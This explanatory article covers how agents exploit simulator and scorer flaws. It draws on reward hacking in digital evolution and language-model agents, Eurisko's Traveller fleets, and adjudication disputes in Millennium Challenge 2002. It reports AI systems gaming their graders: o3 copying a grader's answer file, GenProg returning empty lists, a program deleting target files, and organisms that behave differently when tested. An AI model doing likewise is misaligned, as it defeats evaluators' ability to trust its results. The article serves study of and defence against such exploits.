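# When agents exploit the rules of the simulator they are evaluated in

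## How a simulator's rules shape what an agent learns

A simulator is a system of rules or software that stands in for a real situation and returns the results of actions. Pilots train in simulators, armies rehearse campaigns in them, and researchers use them to train and test artificial agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. All simulators leave things out. This is usually harmless, and a simulator as detailed as the real world would be no easier to use. But an agent that searches for the highest score will sometimes settle on behaviour that scores well only because the designers omitted something or got it wrong, and its score is then poor evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

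A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people or programs make decisions and rules or umpires decide what follows. The Prussian army adopted the modern form in the 1820s. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines wargames as requiring players whose decisions shape events and respond to them, so a computer model of combat is not a wargame by itself, though it may well supply the results. Adjudication means deciding the result of an action. Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules and data, free adjudication relies on an umpire's professional judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication uses tables that the umpire may overrule. In some games the players and umpires agree on what happened. The handbook urges caution in adjudication because a game that overstates or understates the consequences of an event can teach false lessons.

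Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent begins by acting more or less at random. After each action, the simulator returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards actions that preceded high total reward. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) gives the standard form of the goal, which is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a discount factor, usually makes later rewards count for less. A consequence has no influence on what the agent learns if it never enters r or would have happened after the last simulated step.

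Validity is the degree to which a result in the simulator supports the claim about the real world that someone draws from it. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that an AI agent's test score supports a claim about a capability only when success on the test requires that capability. A test may also underrate an agent, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists bugs and clashes between an agent and its test environment among the reasons.

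An artifact is a feature of the simulator that changes results but has no counterpart in the situation being simulated. An exploit is a strategy that scores well because of an artifact, whether or not the agent knows about the artifact or intends to exploit it.

### Five kinds of artifact

The most obvious artifacts are missing physical effects, such as damage, terrain and collision. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports that an agent commanding simulated ground forces learned to send armour across impassable terrain. Older cases come from digital evolution, a search method that copies and mutates programs and keeps the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of them from the researchers involved. In one, from 1997, the task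 was to brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. The search found near-perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which counted as no strain on aircraft or pilot. In another, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got all the atoms stacked on a single point. After they patched their model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

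Adjudication is lenient when the simulator represents an action but lets it succeed too easily. An umpire may let every deception succeed, or a combat table may favour the attacker. In tests of customer-service agents, the closest equivalent is a simulated customer who is too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took a standard test in which a language model plays the customer, and had 451 real people play that role on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers supplied all their information at the outset and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with real people, which the paper calls an "easy mode".

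A simulator can also model an action and its immediate effect correctly but leave out later consequences, such as prosecution, a lost reputation, death or the next battle. In the collection by Lehman and colleagues, an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert baited an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the dead enemy but, because of a bug, did not count the player's own death as a lost life, so the player repeated this until time ran out. In military simulators, such omissions are seldom bugs. Goecks and colleagues note that their trained policies would sacrifice units whenever that raised the final reward, which a human commander might refuse to do. They had already penalized losses, but found it hard to balance that penalty against the agent's other goals.

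A simulator can let an agent win by using information or resources that nobody in the real situation would have. The top difficulty level of the computer opponent in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that the same Army researchers adapted, uses information hidden from ordinary players. An evolved design for an optical system performed twice as well as earlier designs, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick because the specification set no limit on glass. Researchers can also provide unrealistic information by accident. In an experiment on learning which foods were poisonous, the researchers always alternated food and poison, and the winning neural networks ignored the food and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded.

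A faulty scorer can make a result worthless even when the simulated world is perfect. The scorer, which may be a test suite, a formula or a judge, turns what the agent did into a mark. When researchers used the repair program GenProg to fix faulty sorting software, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the software return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured the distance between a program's output and a target file, and one candidate deleted the target files, which gave it and all its rivals perfect marks. Machine-learning researchers call this behavior reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, uses the term broadly to cover both gaming tests and manipulating the environment in which a program runs.

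The borders are soft. The Q\*bert bug, for one, is an absent consequence from the player's side and a scoring error from the programmer's.

### Exploits learned in training and exploits found during a test

An exploit can build up over many training runs without anything in the agent representing the simulator artifact it relies on. This happened in a population of simulated soft robots described in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. When the steps were large enough, the lowest cells of a small body sank into the ground before the software detected the collision and pushed them out, which gave the body free energy. Bodies that happened to be small drifted faster and left more offspring, so later generations became smaller still, until the population consisted of tiny vibrating creatures that slid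 across the floor.

An exploit can also arise when a fully trained model meets a task for the first time and finds the weakness while working on it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models file-handling and programming tasks that contained shortcuts, with instructions that did not mention evaluation or oversight. One task was to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which took roughly eight steps to do legitimately. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them out in two steps. When Thaman removed that folder, the same model completed the task legitimately. According to *BenchShield* (2026), exploits of this kind tend to come in the middle of a run, after legitimate work, so inspecting only the starting state or only the final answer misses them.

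The repair depends on how the agent came to exploit the simulator. If it finds a hole in the rules during a run, closing the hole is enough to stop the exploit. A policy that was rewarded for thousands of exploits in training keeps the habit after the patch and has to be retrained. The two cases are connected, though, because a model may also learn a general readiness to take shortcuts. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the first stage of training. The one whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. This is consistent with a learned readiness to take shortcuts, but all of the models' later training differed, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

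A model that recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently in the test. Digital organisms can evolve similar behaviour without any thought. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The population evolved to stop replicating when given the inputs he used in the test, and to replicate quickly everywhere else.

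### A worked example with illustrative figures

Suppose a simulated fighter pilot can attack an opponent head-on or from behind. A kill scores +1, the loss of one's own aircraft −1, and anything else 0. All the figures here are invented for illustration. (The question itself is real: it came up in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots.)

| Attack | Chance of a kill | Chance of own loss | Value in the simulator | True value |
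|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 − q |
| From behind | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The quantity q is the added probability, which the simulator omits, of losing one's own aircraft to debris or a collision in a head-on attack. Even a small q, anything above 0.05, reverses the right choice. Head-on attacks destroy the opponent 60% of the time, so if the only danger is flying through the wreckage, the choice reverses once debris brings down the attacker in more than one in twelve kills.

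With q at 0.03, the simulator overstates the value of the head-on attack, but the agent still chooses correctly. With q at 0.15, the agent learns the head-on attack and scores 0.40 in the simulator, although that attack is really worth 0.25 and the other is worth 0.35. An inflated score can therefore occur without a wrong choice. If the factor the simulator omits lowered the value of both attacks by the same amount, omitting it would never change the agent's choice.

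Scoring a consequence wrongly can do the same damage as failing to model collisions. If q stays at zero and the loss of an aircraft and its pilot counts as −L, the head-on attack is worth 0.60 − 0.20L and the attack from behind 0.40 − 0.05L. The attack from behind is better only when L exceeds 4/3, so a designer who chooses −1 because it looks symmetrical unintentionally favors the head-on attack.

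The simulated advantage of the head-on attack, 0.05 per engagement, is also far too small for a person to notice. Results of single fights vary so much that it would take about 1,500 engagements of each type for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A training run easily includes that many, but no human pilot flies them, which is one reason agents find faults that years of human use have not revealed.

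### Why stronger search makes it worse

The dogfight has two tactics and one error. Real training searches among vastly more tactics, and errors then mislead the agent even when they are as often pessimistic as optimistic. Suppose 100 tactics are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that each score is right on average. The agent picks the tactic with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. That score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or about 3.9 with 10,000 tactics.

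Economists and decision analysts know this effect from *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which shows that the chosen option should be expected to disappoint even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's smallest example, reproduced on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options are equally good and the chosen one is overrated by 0.85 on average. Muratore and colleagues derive the same effect for reinforcement learning and call it "simulation optimization bias". The average of the best simulated score can never be lower than the best true average, so the trained policy looks better than it is. They warn that this difference can lead to broken hardware when the policy runs on a robot.

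When all the tactics are equally good, choosing the wrong one does no harm beyond disappointment. In a fairer test, their true values vary as widely as the simulator's errors, with both following the standard normal distribution. The best-scoring tactic of 100 is then truly about 1.8 above average, and the simulator overrates it by another 1.8. Among 10,000 tactics, both figures are about 2.7, so a stronger search finds a better tactic but also one that is more overrated. The overrating shrinks when the tactics' true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures. It also shrinks when similar tactics share their errors, as they usually do in a real simulator, because the search then has fewer independent chances of finding a large error.

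But normal errors are the mild case, because exploiting a software bug can earn more points than any legitimate play. A second Q\*bert bug in the collection by Lehman and colleagues kept the first level from ending and kept awarding points, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. When errors are that large, the top-ranked strategies all exploit bugs, and more search only finds them sooner. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Specification gaming* that a weaker algorithm may come closer to what the designer wanted because it cannot find the intricate solution that a stronger one would.

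Checking the simulator against ordinary behaviour gives only limited protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on average but predicts a benefit at its own optimum that does not exist. The optimum lies where data are sparse, and optimising moves the decision there. A flight simulator that matches the records of cautious pilots may be similarly wrong about passes that cautious pilots never fly. One remedy is to look for errors in the situations the agent is learning to seek out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) tests this in a toy world with a windy gap in a wall. A critic, which is a second program that searches for the simulator's mistakes, directs the collection of new data to the gap, and the corrected simulator then models the wind accurately. *Simulation-aided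 Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) instead leaves the simulator's bias in place and combines its easily generated data with real experience.

### When a strange strategy is a discovery

An odd, high-scoring strategy is not always an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising strategies. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished experts and proved pivotal in the match. A simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead. Both agents did what their objective rewarded. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

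That may be true of the strategies by themselves, but outside evidence can still separate most cases. The best evidence is a check that doesn't rely on the suspect component. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solutions to several, but it also exploited artifacts in how some problems were set up, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon". For the finite field Kakeya problem, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking language Lean could verify, so the evidence for that construction doesn't depend on the original evaluator.

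When proof is unavailable, evaluators can use a patched replay, which runs the same task again with one suspected artifact removed and measures how much behaviour and score change. Shao and colleagues define the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it, and it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 in the pairs they could compare. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) applies a harsher version to a small model trained on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. The model failed when it was given a wrong answer instead.

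If a strategy scores worse without some feature of the simulator, that shows it was an exploit only if the feature has no counterpart outside the simulator. Whether the feature has a relevant counterpart depends on what the result is claimed to show. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed too few rules. Its makers assumed there was a bug, but they tried every possible input and the program was right each time. It relied on the order in which the underlying software evaluated rules, which is a real feature for anyone who will run the program on that software. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip, with no simulator involved. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of that one chip. The result is valid as a claim about that chip in that room, but it is no use as a circuit design.

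An agent can produce a correct result without showing the ability the task was meant to test. Shao and colleagues examined a task that asked for an efficient sorting network and whose description mentioned a published optimal solution with 60 comparators. The agent wrote out the published network and got full marks, but that score is no evidence that it can find such a network itself.

In the dogfight, the designer would add debris to the simulator, then fly the old policy again to see how much of its 0.40 came from the lack of debris, and train a new policy to see whether the head-on attack was a mistake. If q turns out to be 0.02, the new agent will still attack head-on, at a true value of 0.38, and pilots who thought the manoeuvre reckless will have learned that it is worth the risk.

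## Eurisko's fleets in the Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, won a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a space wargame within the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. He had never played the game before, but his program Eurisko had spent weeks working on the fleet he entered. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a very different fleet. The main source for both victories is Lenat's own paper, *EURISKO* (1983), in which he explains frankly why the fleets won.

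### What the rules fixed

Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships. More than a hundred pages of rules determined what each component cost and what it did in battle. A ship had about 50 parameters, including its armour, engines, computer and weapons. Most parameters could take around ten values, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every design.

The fleet as a whole also had to meet requirements, which players quote from the rulebook in collins355's discussion *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. For instance, it had to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length, and some of its ships had to be able to collect fuel from a gas giant.

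In battle, players chose targets and decided which ships to put in the front line and which to hold in reserve. Tables and dice determined hits and damage, and there was very little manoeuvring. Lenat considered most battles tactically trivial because the fleets' designs decided them, and that was one reason he picked the game.

The game's designers had already used a computer to look for the best fleet by linear programming. This method finds the best mix of purchases when costs and benefits add up in proportion to the amounts bought. They concluded that about 20 huge ships would be ideal. Most entrants in 1981 brought similar fleets, with one enormous gun on each ship, light armour and fairly high agility.

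### How Eurisko searched for a fleet

Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and it could create and modify them as well as designs. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game, each as a record with labelled slots. The record for the energy gun had a slot for the weapon's worth, on a scale up to 1,000. This value started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that affordable armour could make a ship immune to energy guns.

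Lenat gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the designers' own ideal. Eurisko altered it, threw out illegal variants and simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several design rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the candidates but lowered their worth, and tried something very different.

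The changes were random at first, but it soon became clear that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. One resulting heuristic was to go nearly, but not quite, to the extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships the rules allowed.

Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, says Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computer time by 1982. The two figures are compatible, since they imply about eight minutes a battle.

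Every morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, and he caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

Eurisko's record of each heuristic's discoveries would be a poor check on that estimate. One of the first heuristics the program created rose almost to the maximum worth, and Lenat could not see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Eurisko's search had thus exploited its own scorer before the tournaments, or at least in the same years, and Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code beyond the program's reach.

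### The 1981 fleet

The organisers' magazine printed the winning fleet in 1981. *HG Starships*, a 1995 players' discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, reproduces the designs. The roles in this table come partly from Lenat and partly from players who have studied the listing.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship for the front line |
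| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carrier of one large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroyer of small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small, agile ship that is almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter of uncertain purpose |

The 75 ships of the Eurisko class account for about four-fifths of the listed cost. Lenat writes that in a typical battle, some 20 enemy ships sank about 15 of his in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges the enemy had one ship left and he had 46. In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank roughly 14 times as many ships as each of his, but he had 4.8 times as many ships. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at every enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. His numbers therefore gave him an advantage of 4.8 squared, or about 23, which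 outweighed the enemy's 14-fold advantage per ship.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete, a player who researched the tournaments, uses Lanchester's law to argue that the core of the fleet respected the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. His argument has some merit, since massed numbers win in many models of war. But the law fits this game so well because the game had so little manoeuvre. Numbers would have counted for less in a battle where range and position kept half the ships out of action.

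Other advantages came from details of the rules. The 75 ships were hollowed-out asteroids, a cheap type of hull that also came with extra armour. According to one of the players in doomhunk's discussion, *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, only the largest meson guns could damage them. Missile launchers never ran out of missiles. The rules also made ships easier to hit once they reached 20,000 tons, and two of the larger classes were just under that size.

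The damage rules were generous in a way that Lenat called unrealistic. Most of his ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat except to absorb damage. As Hans Rancke-Madsen explains in the discussion by Munn and colleagues, the defender could choose which weapon in a category a hit destroyed, so a cheap weapon could protect a good one. A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first crew hit still left enough people to run the ship. This trick may not have been used in 1981, because none of the crew sizes in the published listing is 101, although the listing leaves one class's crew blank.

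Eurisko found its strangest tactic by accident. In one simulated battle, the last ship left in a beaten fleet was a lifeboat, and round after round the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko added such a ship to its designs, then searched for a way to destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. It came up with a slow ship that had the best possible targeting computer and one broad-beamed weapon that most players ignored.

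Lenat needed these specialists only in the final, and then only as a threat. His opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. Lenat pointed out that whenever he was losing, he could leave his unhittable ship alone in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. Pete, who defends the rest of the fleet, considers this tactic clearly unacceptable.

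### No later battle to prepare for

After each match the organisers restored the winner's fleet to its original state, so Lenat could lose half his ships in every round at no cost. The same square law shows how much this mattered. The 46 survivors of his typical battle would have outnumbered a fresh fleet of 20 by 2.3 to one. The square of 2.3 is only about 5, well short of 14, and they would have lost. (Had every winner carried its losses forward, his next opponent would have been weaker too, so he might still have won the tournament.)

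The fleet also could not jump home, because it met the jump requirement with drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship throws away. Kenneth Hagler, another contributor to the discussion by Munn and colleagues, noticed that no ship could jump without them. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw to a safe distance and wait 30 days for the power plants to run out of fuel. Hagler added that this did not matter in a one-off tournament. A player in Pete's discussion makes the same point from the rulebook, which required the squadron to be capable of the jump but not to leave again.

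In *What is a Safari Ship?*, a later discussion on the same forum, a player suggests that the result would have been different if each fleet had been required to jump to its next battle with whatever it had left, leaving behind any ships that could not keep up. Heavy losses and discarded fuel tanks would then have put a fleet at a disadvantage, and its designer would have had to plan for that.

### New rules and a second win

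For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. They also made large weapons much cheaper. Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article, quoted in *Rules and Game Conventions*, adds that the agility of the whole fleet now counted. Some of the changes were probably routine. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, reports that the rulebook set out the conditions for 1981, 1982 and 1983 together, and the permitted level of technology seems to have risen by one step a year.

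Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year that would have been too little time to find a winning fleet. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of Eurisko's general heuristics still held. The heuristic of going nearly to the extreme quickly produced a ship with practically no defences. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the year before. Experienced players jeered again, because the fleet still had no large weapons even though these were now cheap. The last opponent again resigned without firing a shot.

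The patches made the 1981 fleet obsolete, and the repair ban removed the threat that had ended the final. But the ban alone would have left Lenat's main strength intact, because he had won the earlier rounds with massed armour and missiles, without that threat. The other changes evidently dealt with the armoured ships, but they also created new combinations of rules that nobody had examined. A revised rulebook is in effect a new simulator and needs a new search for faults. The only such search by the designers that Lenat mentions is the linear-programming study, which had missed his kind of fleet the first time.

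The revision also left a known problem in place. Lenat reports that the organisers planned to ban drop tanks in 1983, two years after his fleet had relied on them. A rule forcing fleets to travel between battles would have solved this problem without a specific ban, and would also have meant that fleets could no longer lose half their ships without consequence. The crew rule and the spare lasers had nothing to do with later battles, so they needed separate fixes.

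In his paper, revised in October 1982, Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 contest. He did not enter it, so the new rules were not tested against Eurisko there. By 1984 he was telling Johnson that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won.

### How much of the story holds up

The magazine's report is good evidence for the 1981 win and the composition of the fleet, because the organisers published it. According to Clark, it called the fleet the "most unique" but did not mention a computer. The claim that Eurisko helped design the fleet therefore depends on Lenat's own account, as does the claim of a request not to return. Some players say "banned", which is stronger than what Lenat said.

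Lenat wrote that the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* lists three tournaments in 1981 with three different winners and no play-off. The other two winners used conventional fleets, so Lenat would probably have beaten them. Metz, in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, describes several hundred people in the hall, but Lenat's six knockout rounds could have included at most 64 fleets.

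Lenat himself mentions a more serious qualification, which is that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place. Its owner, whom these accounts do not name, had discovered the value of many heavily armoured ships, apparently without such a program, so a person could evidently find the main weakness in the rules. Eurisko's distinctive contribution in 1981 was to push the design further and add the unhittable ship and its counter. The two armoured fleets never exchanged fire, so it is unclear which would have won.

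Later retellings are less reliable. In Gladwell's article *How David Beats Goliath*, Lenat remembers the first fleet as a mass of small boats with powerful weapons and "absolutely no defense". But the published designs have some of the heaviest armour in the game, and jonoff, an online commenter, noticed that Lenat's account contradicts Johnson's report. Lenat may have mixed up the two years. One player in doomhunk's discussion swaps the two fleets. Gladwell's article is also the source of Lenat's often-repeated remark that any finite set of rules is "a very incomplete approximation of reality". The 1983 paper makes that point with better examples.

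The 1982 fleet is the hardest part to check because the hobbyists have not found a listing of it. Pete guesses that it relied on short-range weapons and on speed to choose the range, and that it destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest. Another player in his discussion objects that the standard rules don't provide for scuttling, so an umpire must have allowed it. In *What is a Safari Ship?*, a player designed a plausible fast ship around a large meson gun, then noticed that Lenat's fleet had no large weapons.

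*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposes instead testing whether ordinary search methods can produce a winning fleet. If they can, Eurisko's machinery for inventing heuristics was not essential. Lenat's own program may now help as well. He kept the code private and later said he had no copy, but in November 2023, after his death, enthusiasts found it in a Stanford archive together with files on Traveller, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts. seveno4's code repository, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running it on a modern computer. If the program could get from 20 large ships to the armoured fleet without someone removing bad heuristics every morning, the 40% of the credit that Lenat gave it would look too low.

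## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the dispute over its simulated sea battle

Unlike the Traveller players, the American officers who lost a simulated fleet in July 2002 could not look up every rule behind their defeat, because their losses came from dozens of linked computer programs and a control group that could overrule the programs. People still disagree about how much the winner exposed a weakness in the US Navy and how much he benefited from faults in the simulation.

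Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost about $250 million. It was run by US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together. Some 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007, where a rogue general controlled much of a country resembling Iraq or Iran. Blue, the American side, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red, the opposing side, had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. A control group under Gary Luck, a retired Army general, ruled on results. It could intervene to keep play fair and to ensure that every concept was tested in the time available.

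The main concept, rapid decisive operations, was meant to settle in weeks conflicts that used to take months. Two other concepts supported it. Operational net assessment was a shared analysis of the enemy, meant to predict how the enemy would respond to each move, and effects-based operations combined military force with economic, diplomatic and other pressure. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, announced beforehand that Red had "the ability to win here". According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews with most of the senior officers, Van Riper had some reason to doubt this. In a game the year before, the control group had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were.

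### Forty-two models in one battle

Kernan said the experiment linked 42 models when he and its director, Major General Dean Cash, briefed reporters at the Pentagon a month after it ended (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). *Reflections on Building the Joint Experimental Federation*, by Ceranowicz, Torpey and other engineers who linked the models, describes that work. One program simulated ships and the anti-ship missile batteries on shore, another simulated aircraft, and a third simulated most of the land forces. Each program tracked its own vehicles and broadcast their positions to the others. When a missile exploded, the program simulating the target calculated the damage.

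This arrangement could give sensible results only if both programs modeled the missile the same way. The engineers found that some programs treated a near miss as a complete miss and others as a direct hit. In early tests, simulated aircraft kept attacking opponents they had already shot down and followed them into the ground, because one program deleted destroyed aircraft while others let the wreckage fall. The team built a tool that fired each munition at each kind of target. But most of the programs could not report damage in the detail the tool needed, and the tool had no table of correct answers to compare the results with. Ceranowicz and colleagues concluded that there was "no practical way to verify that damage was correct under all conditions".

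They also ran the simulation in real time because live troops and real command equipment were connected to it, so the battle could not be repeated exactly.

### Red strikes first

Van Riper gave his side of the dispute in a secret memo of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The journalist Nate Jones requested its release in 2013, and the Pentagon released a partly censored copy eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024).

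According to Van Riper, Blue left him little choice. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, moved a fleet into the Gulf and issued eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. He tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. Early the next morning, a second group of amphibious ships, which carry landing forces, entered the Gulf through the strait, and he decided to strike first.

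Zenko gives the fullest description of the attack. Red fired missiles from launchers on shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks and tries to intercept them. Nineteen ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Bell said that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper remembered the sinkings taking five or ten minutes.

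Many retellings focus on speedboats. An October 2002 column from the U.S. Naval Institute, based on leaks, described small boats that cruised about until the Americans took them for granted, then attacked when a code word came over the radio in the call to prayer. But in his memo Van Riper lists small boats among the unconventional weapons that "had minimal effects". He was summing up the whole exercise, so the phrase may understate the boats' part in the first ten minutes. Even so, his assessment is hard to reconcile with the popular story that speedboats sank the fleet, and a reporter at the September briefing said Van Riper had blamed cruise missiles for most of the losses.

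### The control group's ruling of four ships

The control group ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had separately assessed the simulated hits and estimated far higher losses. He had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control and firefighting. Van Riper's memo lists both verdicts for each ship, and many vessels that the officer considered out of action were fully operational according to the control group.

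Someone then found that one type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, because of a previously unrecognised limitation in how the models were linked. Van Riper does not explain the mechanism. Ceranowicz and colleagues do not mention the battle, but their description suggests a possible cause, since ships and aircraft belonged to different programs.

The expert went back to his estimate and removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

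His correction was a rough patched replay, done on paper. It favored Blue by assuming that Blue would have intercepted every air-launched missile. That this saved only one ship suggests that most of the others had taken more hits than were needed to disable them. For example, if two hits disable a ship and it has taken five, removing two changes nothing. But the correction left everything else in the battle unchanged. With the fault repaired, Blue would have spent some of its interceptors on air-launched missiles and had fewer for the rest, so other ships might have fared worse. The correction also could not account for any other fault in the battle. It is good evidence that this fault did not cause the loss of the fleet, but it does not validate the remaining losses.

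Van Riper writes that the control group reached the official figure differently, by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF is the joint task force that Bell commanded). He does not say whom he is quoting, but Kernan's own explanation supports him. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg and other forces off San Diego were waiting for a live landing, and Kernan told Zenko that he "had to do the forcible entry piece". Kernan ordered the control group to refloat the ships.

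Jones gives a second reason in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reporting that an adjudicator decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. That would be a correction for realism, and one could test it by examining the ships, missiles and defences in the model. A ruling made to keep the exercise going needs no such evidence, and it does not show how many ships would have sunk.

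### What favoured Blue

Van Riper's most precise complaint is about defence against ballistic missiles. The Navy's standard interceptor could not hit them. A newer version could, but the first 50 were not due until 2008. Blue fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles during the exercise, 67 more than it would have had even if those 50 had arrived a year early. Red, by contrast, had to document each capability before the control group would accept it. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence, and on these figures he was right.

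He also rated most of the restrictions by how much they would distort an assessment of the concepts. The table lists some of these restrictions, with the reasons he says the control group gave.

| Ruling | Reason given | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No major Red attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff and computer operators for 24-hour play | Significant |
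| No Red attacks on Blue forces deploying before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval | Moderate |
| No shooting down of an airliner used in Blue's deployment | The computer that handled deployments was short of memory, so nobody could stop or change the run | Moderate to significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the Red general; later, Blue's response would be too secret for the exercise | Significant |
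| Red troops on two of four disputed islands must surrender | Blue could not assemble enough force to attack all four | Moderate |

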